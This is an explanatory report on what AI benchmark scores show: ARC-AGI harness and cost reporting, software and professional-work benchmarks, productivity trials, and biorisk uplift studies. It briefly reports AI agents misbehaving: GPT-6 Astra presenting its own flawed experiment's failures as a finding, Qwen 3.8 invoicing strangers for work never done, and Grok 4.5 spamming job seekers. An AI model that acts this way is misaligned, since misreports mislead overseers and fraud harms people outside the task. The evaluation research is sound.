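ARC Prize had also tested how well such tailoring carries over. It hired researchers to build general harnesses, showing them only three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that a harness built for particular games does not reliably help with new ones.

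The public results were still a useful warning. By the end of July, Zeng and colleagues had reported 99% with Claude models, when the best official score was 30.2%. About five weeks later, Astra reached 99.9% on the hidden games with general settings and no software written for the benchmark. Although the public scores came from the wrong games, taking them at face value would have been only slightly premature, and anyone who ignored them would have been surprised in September.

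### Which score matters for safety?

ARC Prize uses a plain harness because it wants to measure the model, not the ingenuity of the people who wrote the software around it. It gives every model the same short prompt and no tools, and argues that a truly general system would not need outside help with an unfamiliar task. A plain harness also helps planners follow progress over time, because if the harness changes whenever the model does, they cannot tell which of them improved.

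Even a standard harness can change. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* mentions that the foundation had reworded its prompt to invite models to carry notes forward. The launch scores and later scores therefore don't come from exactly the same test.

Safety planners also need to know what people can do with a model, and users outside a test centre aren't limited to a plain harness. The settings OpenAI recommended were already standard in ChatGPT and Codex, so the official 7.8% understated what the model could do for ordinary customers. A determined attacker can go further and spend weeks building software for one purpose. By that reasoning, the relevant score is the highest anyone can get.

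But treating every specialised result as a measure of what an attacker could do would exaggerate the danger. The engineers who raised Claude Opus 5 to 100% had 25 public games to practise on, exact scores after every attempt and a company's resources. A criminal may have none of these. Specialised results may also not transfer, as the Duke harness's success on one puzzle game did not carry over to the next.

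For most safety decisions, the score with general settings is the best starting point, because it reflects software that any customer can use and that nobody designed for the test. The specialised score is more useful as a forecast, because an advantage that takes a skilled team weeks to create may be a default setting a year later. ARC Prize expects the best ideas from outside harnesses to end up inside the models. This happened with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step. Researchers first applied the technique to existing models, and OpenAI later built the idea into o1.

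To find out whether a model could help with a particular hazard, evaluators need to do the elicitation themselves, on tasks close to that hazard. OpenAI's investigation is a good example. Its staff read the failed attempts, looked for causes outside the model, fixed them and ran the test again. OpenAI credits ARC Prize's similar analysis of GPT-5.5's failures as its inspiration. The final test should be on tasks that the evaluators did not use while improving the harness. Without this work, a low score that a developer offers as proof of safety may reflect only a lack of effort to elicit the model's abilities.

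### How fast the price of a score falls

A high cost limits who can use an ability, but rarely for long. On ARC-AGI-1, the price fell 1,300-fold in the 19 months between the smaller o3 run and DeepSeek's model, or about 90-fold a year.

On ARC-AGI-2, the price of a score above 50% fell even faster, by a factor of about 750 between December 2025 and July 2026. The fall looks steeper than it was because it is measured from Poetiq's record-setting system, which was unusually expensive. Measured from the much cheaper Claude Opus 4.5, the price fell 55-fold over the same period, while the score rose by 24 points.

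Price is also a poor guide to quality at any one time. In mid-2025, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's o3-pro at 4.9% on ARC-AGI-2 for $7.55 a puzzle, while Claude Opus 4 scored 8.6% for $1.93.

These rates probably overstate how fast other abilities get cheaper, since tasks less familiar to the models than ARC's puzzles may get cheaper much more slowly. Getting the best score so far on a new test also remains expensive. Claude Opus 4.8's score of 1.5% on ARC-AGI-3 cost more than $10,000 in fees, and Astra's score of 99.9% a few months later cost nearly twice as much.

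A planner can best interpret a high price by estimating how long it will take to fall to an affordable level. Suppose one success at some harmful task costs $100,000 in computing, and the people the planner worries about can afford $1,000. The price has to fall 100-fold, which takes two years if it falls ten-fold a year and about one year at the rate seen on ARC-AGI-1. A planner who needs three years to prepare should start now in either case.

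### What a headline score should state

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", without giving the harness or the cost in that sentence. Chollet accepts companies using different settings as long as they clearly report those settings and the cost. OpenAI wants comparisons to use the settings in its products. Both positions are reasonable, and readers can use either kind of score if they know which one they have.

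At a minimum, a headline score should come with:

- the exact version of the model and its reasoning effort
- the harness, including any tools and memory, and whether anyone built it for the test
- the number of attempts per task, and how the system chose the final answer
- the total cost, or the cost per task
- the set of tasks, whether developers could see them, and who ran the test.

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on 55 hidden games in a test that ARC Prize ran for $18,817, using high reasoning effort and a general-purpose adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between moves. When the model had to rely on its own notes, it scored 54.8% at the same effort, and the test cost more than twice as much.

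## Does a model that passes the test do the job?

A benchmark result can be a poor guide to what a model can do at work, even if the questions were secret, the answer key was correct and the budget was stated. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) judges construct validity by the claim a score is meant to support, so the same test can be valid for one claim and not another. For example, full marks in a written driving test are good evidence that somebody knows the traffic rules, but weak evidence that they can park.

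### How an exam can miss the job

A typical question from a medical licensing exam describes a patient in one paragraph and asks for the most likely diagnosis. The question's writer has already picked out the facts that matter. A doctor has to get those facts from a patient who may forget a symptom, and from records that may be wrong. The exam question takes a minute or two, a computer can grade it, and a wrong answer loses one mark. Treatment can last for months and involve nurses, specialists and relatives, and a mistake can kill the patient.

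A model that does well on an exam can still fail at a job simply because the job is longer. Suppose a job has ten independent steps, a model gets each one right 90% of the time, and nobody corrects its mistakes. The model then completes the whole job correctly 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the time. At 99% per step, it completes about 90% of jobs. An exam that tests the steps separately would show a rise from 90% to 99%, which looks like a small gain on a nearly saturated test.

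Fewer than 10% of the language-model benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues used complete real-world tasks, and 81% relied at least partly on exact matches with an answer key. For the review, 29 experts assessed 445 papers that introduced a benchmark, selected from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences. Only 53% of the 445 papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 31% compared their results with a more realistic setting. The choice of questions can also make a score misleading. For example, a mathematics contest that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to handle by hand, so a high score there doesn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

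These percentages are approximate. When two experts assessed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also stops at 2024, before most of the tests built from professional work appeared.

### The professional exams of 2023

In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated US bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. The same month, Microsoft researchers reported that it had comfortably passed practice material for the medical licensing exam. These results were evidence of professional knowledge, but they didn't measure fees, staffing, working hours or mistakes, which would show whether the work of lawyers and doctors had changed.

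Lawyers have since built a test that is closer to their work. Harvey LAB, which appears in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, has 1,749 tasks from 24 areas of practice and marks finished products such as memos and edited contracts. The best model listed, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scores 27.4%, more than three years after GPT-4 passed the bar exam. Anyone who took the bar exam result to mean that a model could practise law was therefore years too early. Models may still have changed how lawyers work since 2022, because even a draft that would fail the marking scheme can save a lawyer time.

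### What SWE-bench Verified left out

The evidence is better for software, because researchers have examined the test, the quality of the models' work and the time programmers save. In a report for Epoch AI, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) analyzed the best-known programming benchmark. Engineers had estimated that 39% of its 500 tasks would take an experienced programmer less than 15 minutes, another 52% less than an hour, and only three tasks more than four hours. Bug fixes made up 87% of the tasks, and nearly half came from a single project, the web framework Django.

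This was partly because the benchmark's makers kept only problems with clear descriptions and automatic tests, which removed much of the vague work that programmers do. Brand and Denain concluded that saturation would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized problems in Python projects on their own. They did not extend that claim to designing systems or developing new features.

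Faults and leaks weaken even the narrower claim, and a repair that passes the tests may still be unacceptable to the maintainers who run the project. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 repairs by AI models. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do autonomously, and a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

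They also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. METR corrected for this strictness by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval counts as 50%. The corrected approval rates still averaged about 24 percentage points below the automatic scores. Roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests would not have gone into the project. Some had poor style, some broke other code and some did not fix the problem.

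The models had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer normally revises a change after criticism. OpenAI points out that the original repairs often resulted from long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. METR thinks that better prompting or feedback could solve many of the problems it found, and the newest model it tested dated from September 2025. The study is therefore good evidence that a test score overstates how much finished work a model delivers unaided, but weaker evidence about what the same model could do when working with a colleague.

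### Did AI make programmers faster?

A randomised trial can directly measure how AI affects human work. For the METR study *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 programmers. They worked on 246 real tasks of about two hours each, in large projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. The researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each task. When it was, most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

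Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted savings of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. At the time, the best models could solve about half of SWE-bench Verified without help.

The participants knew their projects extremely well, which left less for an assistant to add, and only 44% of them had used Cursor before. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a different result from a trial in which 96 Google engineers were given an assigned task. Those with AI finished about 21% faster, although the estimate is imprecise. The trials suggest that the same kind of tool can help with an assigned task and slow down an expert working in familiar code.

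METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The new estimates suggested a gain, but both ranges include zero.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten programmers who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Newly recruited programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a gain of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the programmers had expected AI to help substantially.

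By then the method had become unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR that they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. Others declined to take part, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Some ran several agents at once and could not say how long each task had taken.

A trial can miss a large effect if participants withhold tasks from it. Suppose a programmer's tasks are all equally long, and AI halves the time for a third of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 17% of the programmer's time, but the trial will find no saving if the programmer withholds every task on which AI helps. METR's participants withheld some of their tasks, so METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound.

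Surveys avoid this problem, but respondents can misjudge how much AI helps them. Anthropic's engineers reported a 50% productivity gain in late 2025, according to O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck*. Participants in METR's first trial misjudged the effect of AI by about 39 percentage points, so a self-reported gain of 50% might correspond to a small actual gain.

### Tests built from real work

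Newer benchmarks are meant to reduce the gap by using tasks from actual occupations. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses projects that freelancers completed for paying clients. APEX-Agents, from Mercor, covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, February 2026) compares the three.

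| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 | 480 | 240 |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Marking | Experts compare AI and human work | AI checks a list of required facts | Experts compare AI and human work |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

The GDPval score is the share of comparisons in which experts rated the AI's work as good as the human's or better. They preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work in 60% of cases, called 14% a tie and preferred the human's in 26%. On the Remote Labor Index, the best model produced work as good as the freelancer's in only one in 25 projects. Many of those projects require video, animation or 3D models, and the test software lacks common professional programs such as Photoshop, so the scores probably understate what the models could do.

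Task length does not explain the order of these scores, because APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks but was much harder than GDPval. GDPval gives the model exactly the files it needs, while APEX-Agents mixes the relevant files with irrelevant ones. The APEX-Agents tasks were also adjusted to make them harder for models.

That difficulty did not last. Mercor's *APEX newsletter* now lists 82.4% for Gemini 4 Argon, which scores 27.4% on Harvey LAB. Both tests include legal work, so two planners who each saw only one test could reach almost opposite conclusions about AI lawyers. Progress on GDPval looks slower because there was less room to improve. Mercor's *The GDPval leaderboard* gives a top score of 79.9% on the 220 public tasks, though this may not be comparable with OpenAI's 74%.

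A model with a perfect GDPval score would still be untested on much of human work. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* describes an analysis in which GDPval covered 47.8% of work activities, more than any other benchmark examined. All the benchmarks together covered 56.5%.

### A research institute tries to automate itself

By February 2026, GDPval scores had reached the level of human experts, while the economic effects of AI remained small. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how its researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks from his own work. The agents failed at all three. An agent asked to move a finished article into the newsletter's publishing system copied the main text but invented the footnotes. Ho gave AI about a 10% chance of managing this task by the end of the year.

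Epoch AI turned the idea into a regular test, with 11 tasks in the first round (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would set for an employee. Epoch AI would still have rejected or sent back their work on every task. In one task, GPT-6 Astra designed an experiment that limited text so tightly that 22% of the runs could not produce an answer. It then presented these failures as a discovery about the models it was testing.

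The institute had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Staff now leave part of that work to AI. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two newest, met the employee standard.

Partial success of this kind can change a job without replacing the person who does it. Brand and Burnham expected workers to spend less time doing tasks and more time delegating and checking. Surveys so far fit this expectation. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* notes that people who use AI at work mostly use it for part of a task.

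### Agents that ran real businesses

On 30 November 2026, three leading models started 15 small businesses with real money. Each business had $1,000, a bank account and a website, and the models could choose what to sell but had no human help (Faisal 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists a loss for every business.

| Model, five businesses each | Sales | Average loss per business |
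|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing and won because it spent little. It turned away customers because it read a rule about delivery within 24 hours too strictly. Claude Fable 5.2 took in $698, mostly from funeral programmes and energy-code reports for builders, but spent more than that on advertising. Real customers were much harder to win than simulated ones. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates a year of running a vending machine business, GPT-6 Astra finishes with $15,515 on average.

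The losses are weaker evidence against the model than they seem, because few people could start a business from nothing and make a profit in 77 hours, and Andon Labs did not run a human comparison group. The rate at which advertisements led to sales is a more useful result. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on Claude's advertisements bought something, a little under half the rate of roughly 4% for a typical business run by people.

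An agent that fails at its job can still cause harm. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which seven agents earned no revenue. But Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it had never done, and xAI's Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. A planner who waited for agents to become good at business would have missed this risk.

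### Where work has changed

By mid-2026, agents were finishing software projects far larger than anything in SWE-bench. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code into Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) in the newsletter Engineer's Codex. The engineer who did most of the work estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

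Rewriting an existing program suits AI agents unusually well because an agent can check the new program against the old one thousands of times without asking anyone. These projects are strong evidence that agents can now do long tasks, but weaker evidence that they can do work where people must first agree on what they want.

AI research itself has also sped up. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic that drew on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. The estimate also concerns progress on well-specified tasks, which benchmarks already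 cover best.

Research can speed up without being fully automated. If AI does a share f of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole job goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast, so research would double in speed if AI did half the work. METR's estimate is therefore compatible with Epoch AI's view in October that AI could not yet automate AI research.

### A lasting defect or a delay?

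The gap between test and job comes partly from how benchmarks are made. Their makers need clear instructions and quick, consistent marking, so each new test tends to leave out the same vague and social parts of work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but adds that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

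For any particular task, however, models have often become able to do the job some time after passing the test. In early 2025, models solved about half of SWE-bench Verified but slowed down experienced programmers who used them. A little over a year later, agents were rewriting whole programs. The delay was about five months if measured from February 2026, when the best score was already close to the benchmark's estimated ceiling. In law, the delay has lasted more than three years since models passed the bar exam, and it isn't over. The difference probably has much to do with how easy the work is to check, because you can test a program by running it but need another lawyer to judge a legal memo.

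A saturated test is therefore more useful as a rough early warning of the work AI will do than as a description of the work it does now. The warning time is short where a computer can check the result, and long and uncertain where people have to judge it. Planners who need two years to prepare for automated software work could not have waited for proof that AI was speeding programmers up. In METR's trials, the evidence went from a slowdown to a probable speedup in less than a year, and by then many programmers were no longer willing to work without AI.

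## Do high biology scores show that a model helps people cause harm?

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on laboratory problems from their own specialities, according to Luca Righetti's post for METR (2026). That summer, 153 beginners spent eight weeks in a real laboratory. About half could use o3 and similar models, and the rest had only the internet. The AI group was no more likely than the internet-only group to complete the main tasks. Planners can therefore check high exam scores against an uplift study, which compares people working with AI to people working without it.

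### What the biology tests ask

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the biorisk tests of eight AI developers and found that the developers used three public benchmarks most often.

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology. Its makers wanted to help researchers remove such knowledge from models. Ho and Berg thought that many of the questions resembled a science quiz. LAB-Bench tests whether a model would make a useful research assistant. In one part, the model has to spot an error inserted into a published procedure. A real user could look up the correct version, so it's unclear how much this task reveals about risk.

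Questions in the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) describe an experiment, often with a picture, and require the test-taker to identify what went wrong or what to do next. They draw on practical know-how that is hard to find online. Ho and Berg considered the VCT much more informative than the other two.

LAB-Bench came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about faulty procedures, close to the about 79% scored by experts with internet access, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. Ho and Berg described both LAB-Bench and WMDP as largely saturated by June 2025, when models had passed the expert scores on most public biology tests.

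The VCT is taking longer to saturate. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development* lists 48% for Claude Opus 4.5, and *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card, gives 57% for Claude Mythos Preview. Both models score far above the experts, but there is still room for higher scores.

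### What lies between an answer and harm

Someone who knows the right answers still has to turn them into a workable plan, obtain materials and equipment, do the physical work and keep going when it fails. Much of the physical work depends on tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to put into words, such as recognising by eye when cells are unhealthy.

| Kind of test | Practical problems | Planning | Hands-on skill | Materials | Persistence |
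|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | no | no | no | no | no |
| LAB-Bench | partly | no | no | no | no |
| VCT | on paper | no | described in words | no | no |
| Planning trial with people | on paper | yes | no | on paper | up to two days |
| Laboratory trial with people | yes | partly | yes | supplied | eight weeks |
| AI agent in a simulated laboratory | simulated | yes | simulated | assumed | simulated weeks |

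How much AI can increase successes depends on which step holds people back. If a share p of people who attempt something can already get past one step without AI, perfect AI help with that step that changes nothing else can multiply the number of successes by at most 1/p. Perfect help with knowledge could therefore at most double the successes if half of those people already have the knowledge they need, but could increase them up to twentyfold if only one in twenty has it.

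Two planners can agree that a model knows more virology than an expert and still disagree about the danger. Sceptics think a lack of skill, equipment or materials stops most attempts to cause harm, so better knowledge adds little to the risk. Ho and Berg took this view seriously but pointed out that many people already have access to laboratories. They also thought sceptics might overstate the importance of manual skill, because virologists do not generally rank it far above other obstacles.

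### Trials in which people wrote plans

The first uplift studies tested planning. In a 2023 RAND experiment, 36 people tried to plan a biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet. Experts who graded the plans found no statistically significant difference between those made with a model and those made without one. The participants used public models, which sometimes refused to help, so the experiment measured the safeguards as well as the models' knowledge.

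In a study published in January 2024, OpenAI gave a set of planning questions to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, some of whom could use a research version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it, but neither difference was statistically significant.

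Later models helped more. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored much higher than the internet-only group and made far fewer critical errors. Each group had only 8 to 10 people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). That report lists no comparable trial for six other developers, though Ho and Berg mention one by Meta for Llama 3.

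Outsiders could not easily interpret Anthropic's result. Ho and Berg noted that the company's threshold for significant additional risk was a fivefold gain over the internet-only group, which had scored 25%. That would mean a score of 125%, and Anthropic had not published the scale. Developers have good reason to keep some details of such tests secret, but Ho and Berg doubted that publishing the range of possible scores would help an attacker. They also found that four of the eight developers had published no biological risk tests.

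The same company's tests of Claude Mythos Preview suggest that AI help with planning improved again in 2026. *RSP Evaluations* lists an average of 4.3 critical failures for participants who used that model in a virology trial, compared with 6.6 for those who used Claude Opus 4.6. Average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent. This is good evidence that AI improves plans, but plans with an average of more than four critical failures are still far from workable.

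### Beginners at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI helps people without biology training solve biology problems at a computer. The team, mostly from Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, gave beginners eight sets of difficult tasks, including parts of the VCT and LAB-Bench. Ten people without a science background alternated between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, each worked under one of the two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

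Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison favors the beginners.

Scores can rise several-fold and still be low. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, puts beginners' average accuracy at about 5% without AI and 17% with it. But on several of the tests, including the VCT, a question counts as correct only if the test-taker identifies all the true statements in a list of 4 to 10. If a list has five statements and each judgement is independent, a score of 5% means judging each statement correctly 55% of the time, and a score of 17% means 70%.

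| Score with all-or-nothing marking | Accuracy on each of five statements |
|---|---|
| 5% | 55% |
| 17% | 70% |
| 22% (experts on the VCT) | 74% |
| 57% (Claude Mythos Preview on the VCT) | 89% |

The models alone often did better than the beginners using them. Zhang and colleagues concluded that people were not using the models' full capabilities. Safeguards were not much of an obstacle, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

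### Beginners in a laboratory

Earlier laboratory trials were too small to support firm conclusions. Anthropic ran a pilot with eight people in 2024 and saw no benefit from Claude, but participants did surprisingly well on the basic tasks with or without AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a similar comparison that Los Alamos National Laboratory ran with ten employees who had never done laboratory work. It also found no statistically significant difference.

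*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a much larger trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI in biology. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants, mostly undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions or teacher. The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

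Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The AI group did better on some other measures. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at keeping human cells alive, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the team combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The most probable interpretation is a modest benefit, although the data are also compatible with no benefit.

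The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast what share of each group would finish the core tasks. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting events.

| Median forecast or result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
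| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

### How much does the null result rule out?

The trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Using the internet group's actual rate, they calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

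The trial would have found no significant benefit 64% of the time if AI had doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if AI had no effect. The likelihood ratio is 64/95, or 0.67, so a planner who thought a doubling 20% likely should lower that estimate only to 14%. For a tripling, the ratio is 27/95, or 0.28, and the estimate falls from 20% to 7%. The evidence against a tripling is somewhat stronger than this ratio suggests, because the AI group did slightly worse than the other group.

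Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly concludes, with some confidence, that there was no large effect. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. That is more than four times as many people as Active Site recruited.

The participants may also have used AI badly. They had four hours of training in how to use it, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. But people who used AI more did not do better on the cell task. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that watching someone do the work can teach things that written advice does not.

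### Was knowledge the bottleneck?

At first, the trial appeared to show that hands-on skill was the main obstacle. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials and method before doing the physical work. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, but only 12 finished the task.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) checks these records against the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Many participants requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 of the 60 made choices that could have worked, and the models often gave wrong advice.

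The number of people who chose correctly affects how much better advice could have helped. If 56 people had chosen correctly, perfect advice could have raised the number of successes only from 12 to about 13. If only 29 had, it could have raised the number to about 25, assuming that the others were equally good at the physical work. That assumption is generous, since people who choose correctly may also be more careful in the laboratory. Even so, the models were probably responsible for part of the failure that looked like clumsiness.

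The same models had outperformed experts on biology tests. Test questions, like those on a medical licensing exam, already contain the relevant facts, whereas a beginner asking for help may leave out something essential and not notice that the answer is wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 handle poorly written questions much more reliably than the 2025 models did and no longer make several of the earlier mistakes. The researchers expect that a new trial could show a larger benefit.

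Other SecureBio scientists doubt that inexperience offers much protection. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this claim, since more than half of the internet group completed the cell task, which the trial's designers had expected to be difficult. But fewer than 10% of that group completed all three core tasks, even though they were given the equipment and materials.

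Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, went further and argued that existing models could already guide motivated users through weapons development. The later trial is evidence against a large benefit for ordinary beginners with eight weeks to work, but it is weaker evidence about someone with some training, a strong motive and a year. They may benefit more from AI because they can recognise bad advice and ask better questions.

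### What newer models can do

By 2026, developers were reporting that models helped experts as well as beginners. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* states that Claude Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biology tasks. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes "meaningful expert uplift" on tasks that could serve good or harmful ends, but adds that the model needed human input because its judgement was limited.

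*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a test of real research decisions that is unrelated to the older LAB-Bench, points to the same weakness. It gave AI agents the records from 20 points where a laboratory had to choose its next experiment. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge but had failed to apply it.

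Developers are also testing models on longer laboratory tasks. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to design experiments on harmless organisms, operate instruments and recover from mistakes over what would be several weeks of work. If automated equipment can do the physical work, a beginner's lack of manual skill will matter less. But the simulation assumes an advanced, well-resourced facility, one of the hardest things for an attacker to obtain. OpenAI acknowledges that it has not yet decided what result would be worrying, so the test cannot yet serve as a trigger.

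The 2025 trial is therefore out of date as a measure of current models. The newer results make a larger benefit to beginners more plausible, but they come from planning exercises, experts and simulations, so they don't measure what a beginner could now do in a laboratory.

### Which result would justify a change of plan?

A much higher success rate among beginners using current models would be strong evidence, especially across the whole sequence of tasks. Righetti gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect. A trial of the same size would detect such a gain roughly four times in five if the starting rate were 6.6%. The absolute gain matters more than the multiple, because a fivefold rise from 0.1% to 0.5% would leave almost everyone failing.

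Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters what such a result would mean for the risk of a major outbreak in 2028. They counted any outbreak that people caused, by accident or on purpose, and that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median forecast was 0.3% before the forecasters learned the trial's results and 0.2% afterwards. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. If a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without it, their median forecast would be 0.7%.

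Suppose a safety measure costs $2 billion and would halve the risk of an outbreak that does $1 trillion of damage. A rise in that risk to 0.7% could change the decision about whether to adopt the measure.

| Forecast | Chance of an outbreak | Expected saving | Worth $2 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 0.3% | $1.5 billion | no |
| After the 2025 result | 0.2% | $1 billion | no |
| After a fivefold gain in a repeat | 0.7% | $3.5 billion | yes |

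The forecasts are only opinions, and virologists predicted the trial's results badly. The calculation still shows that a positive result could justify a costly measure even if nobody thought an outbreak was likely. It also shows why a trial is worth paying for. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench.

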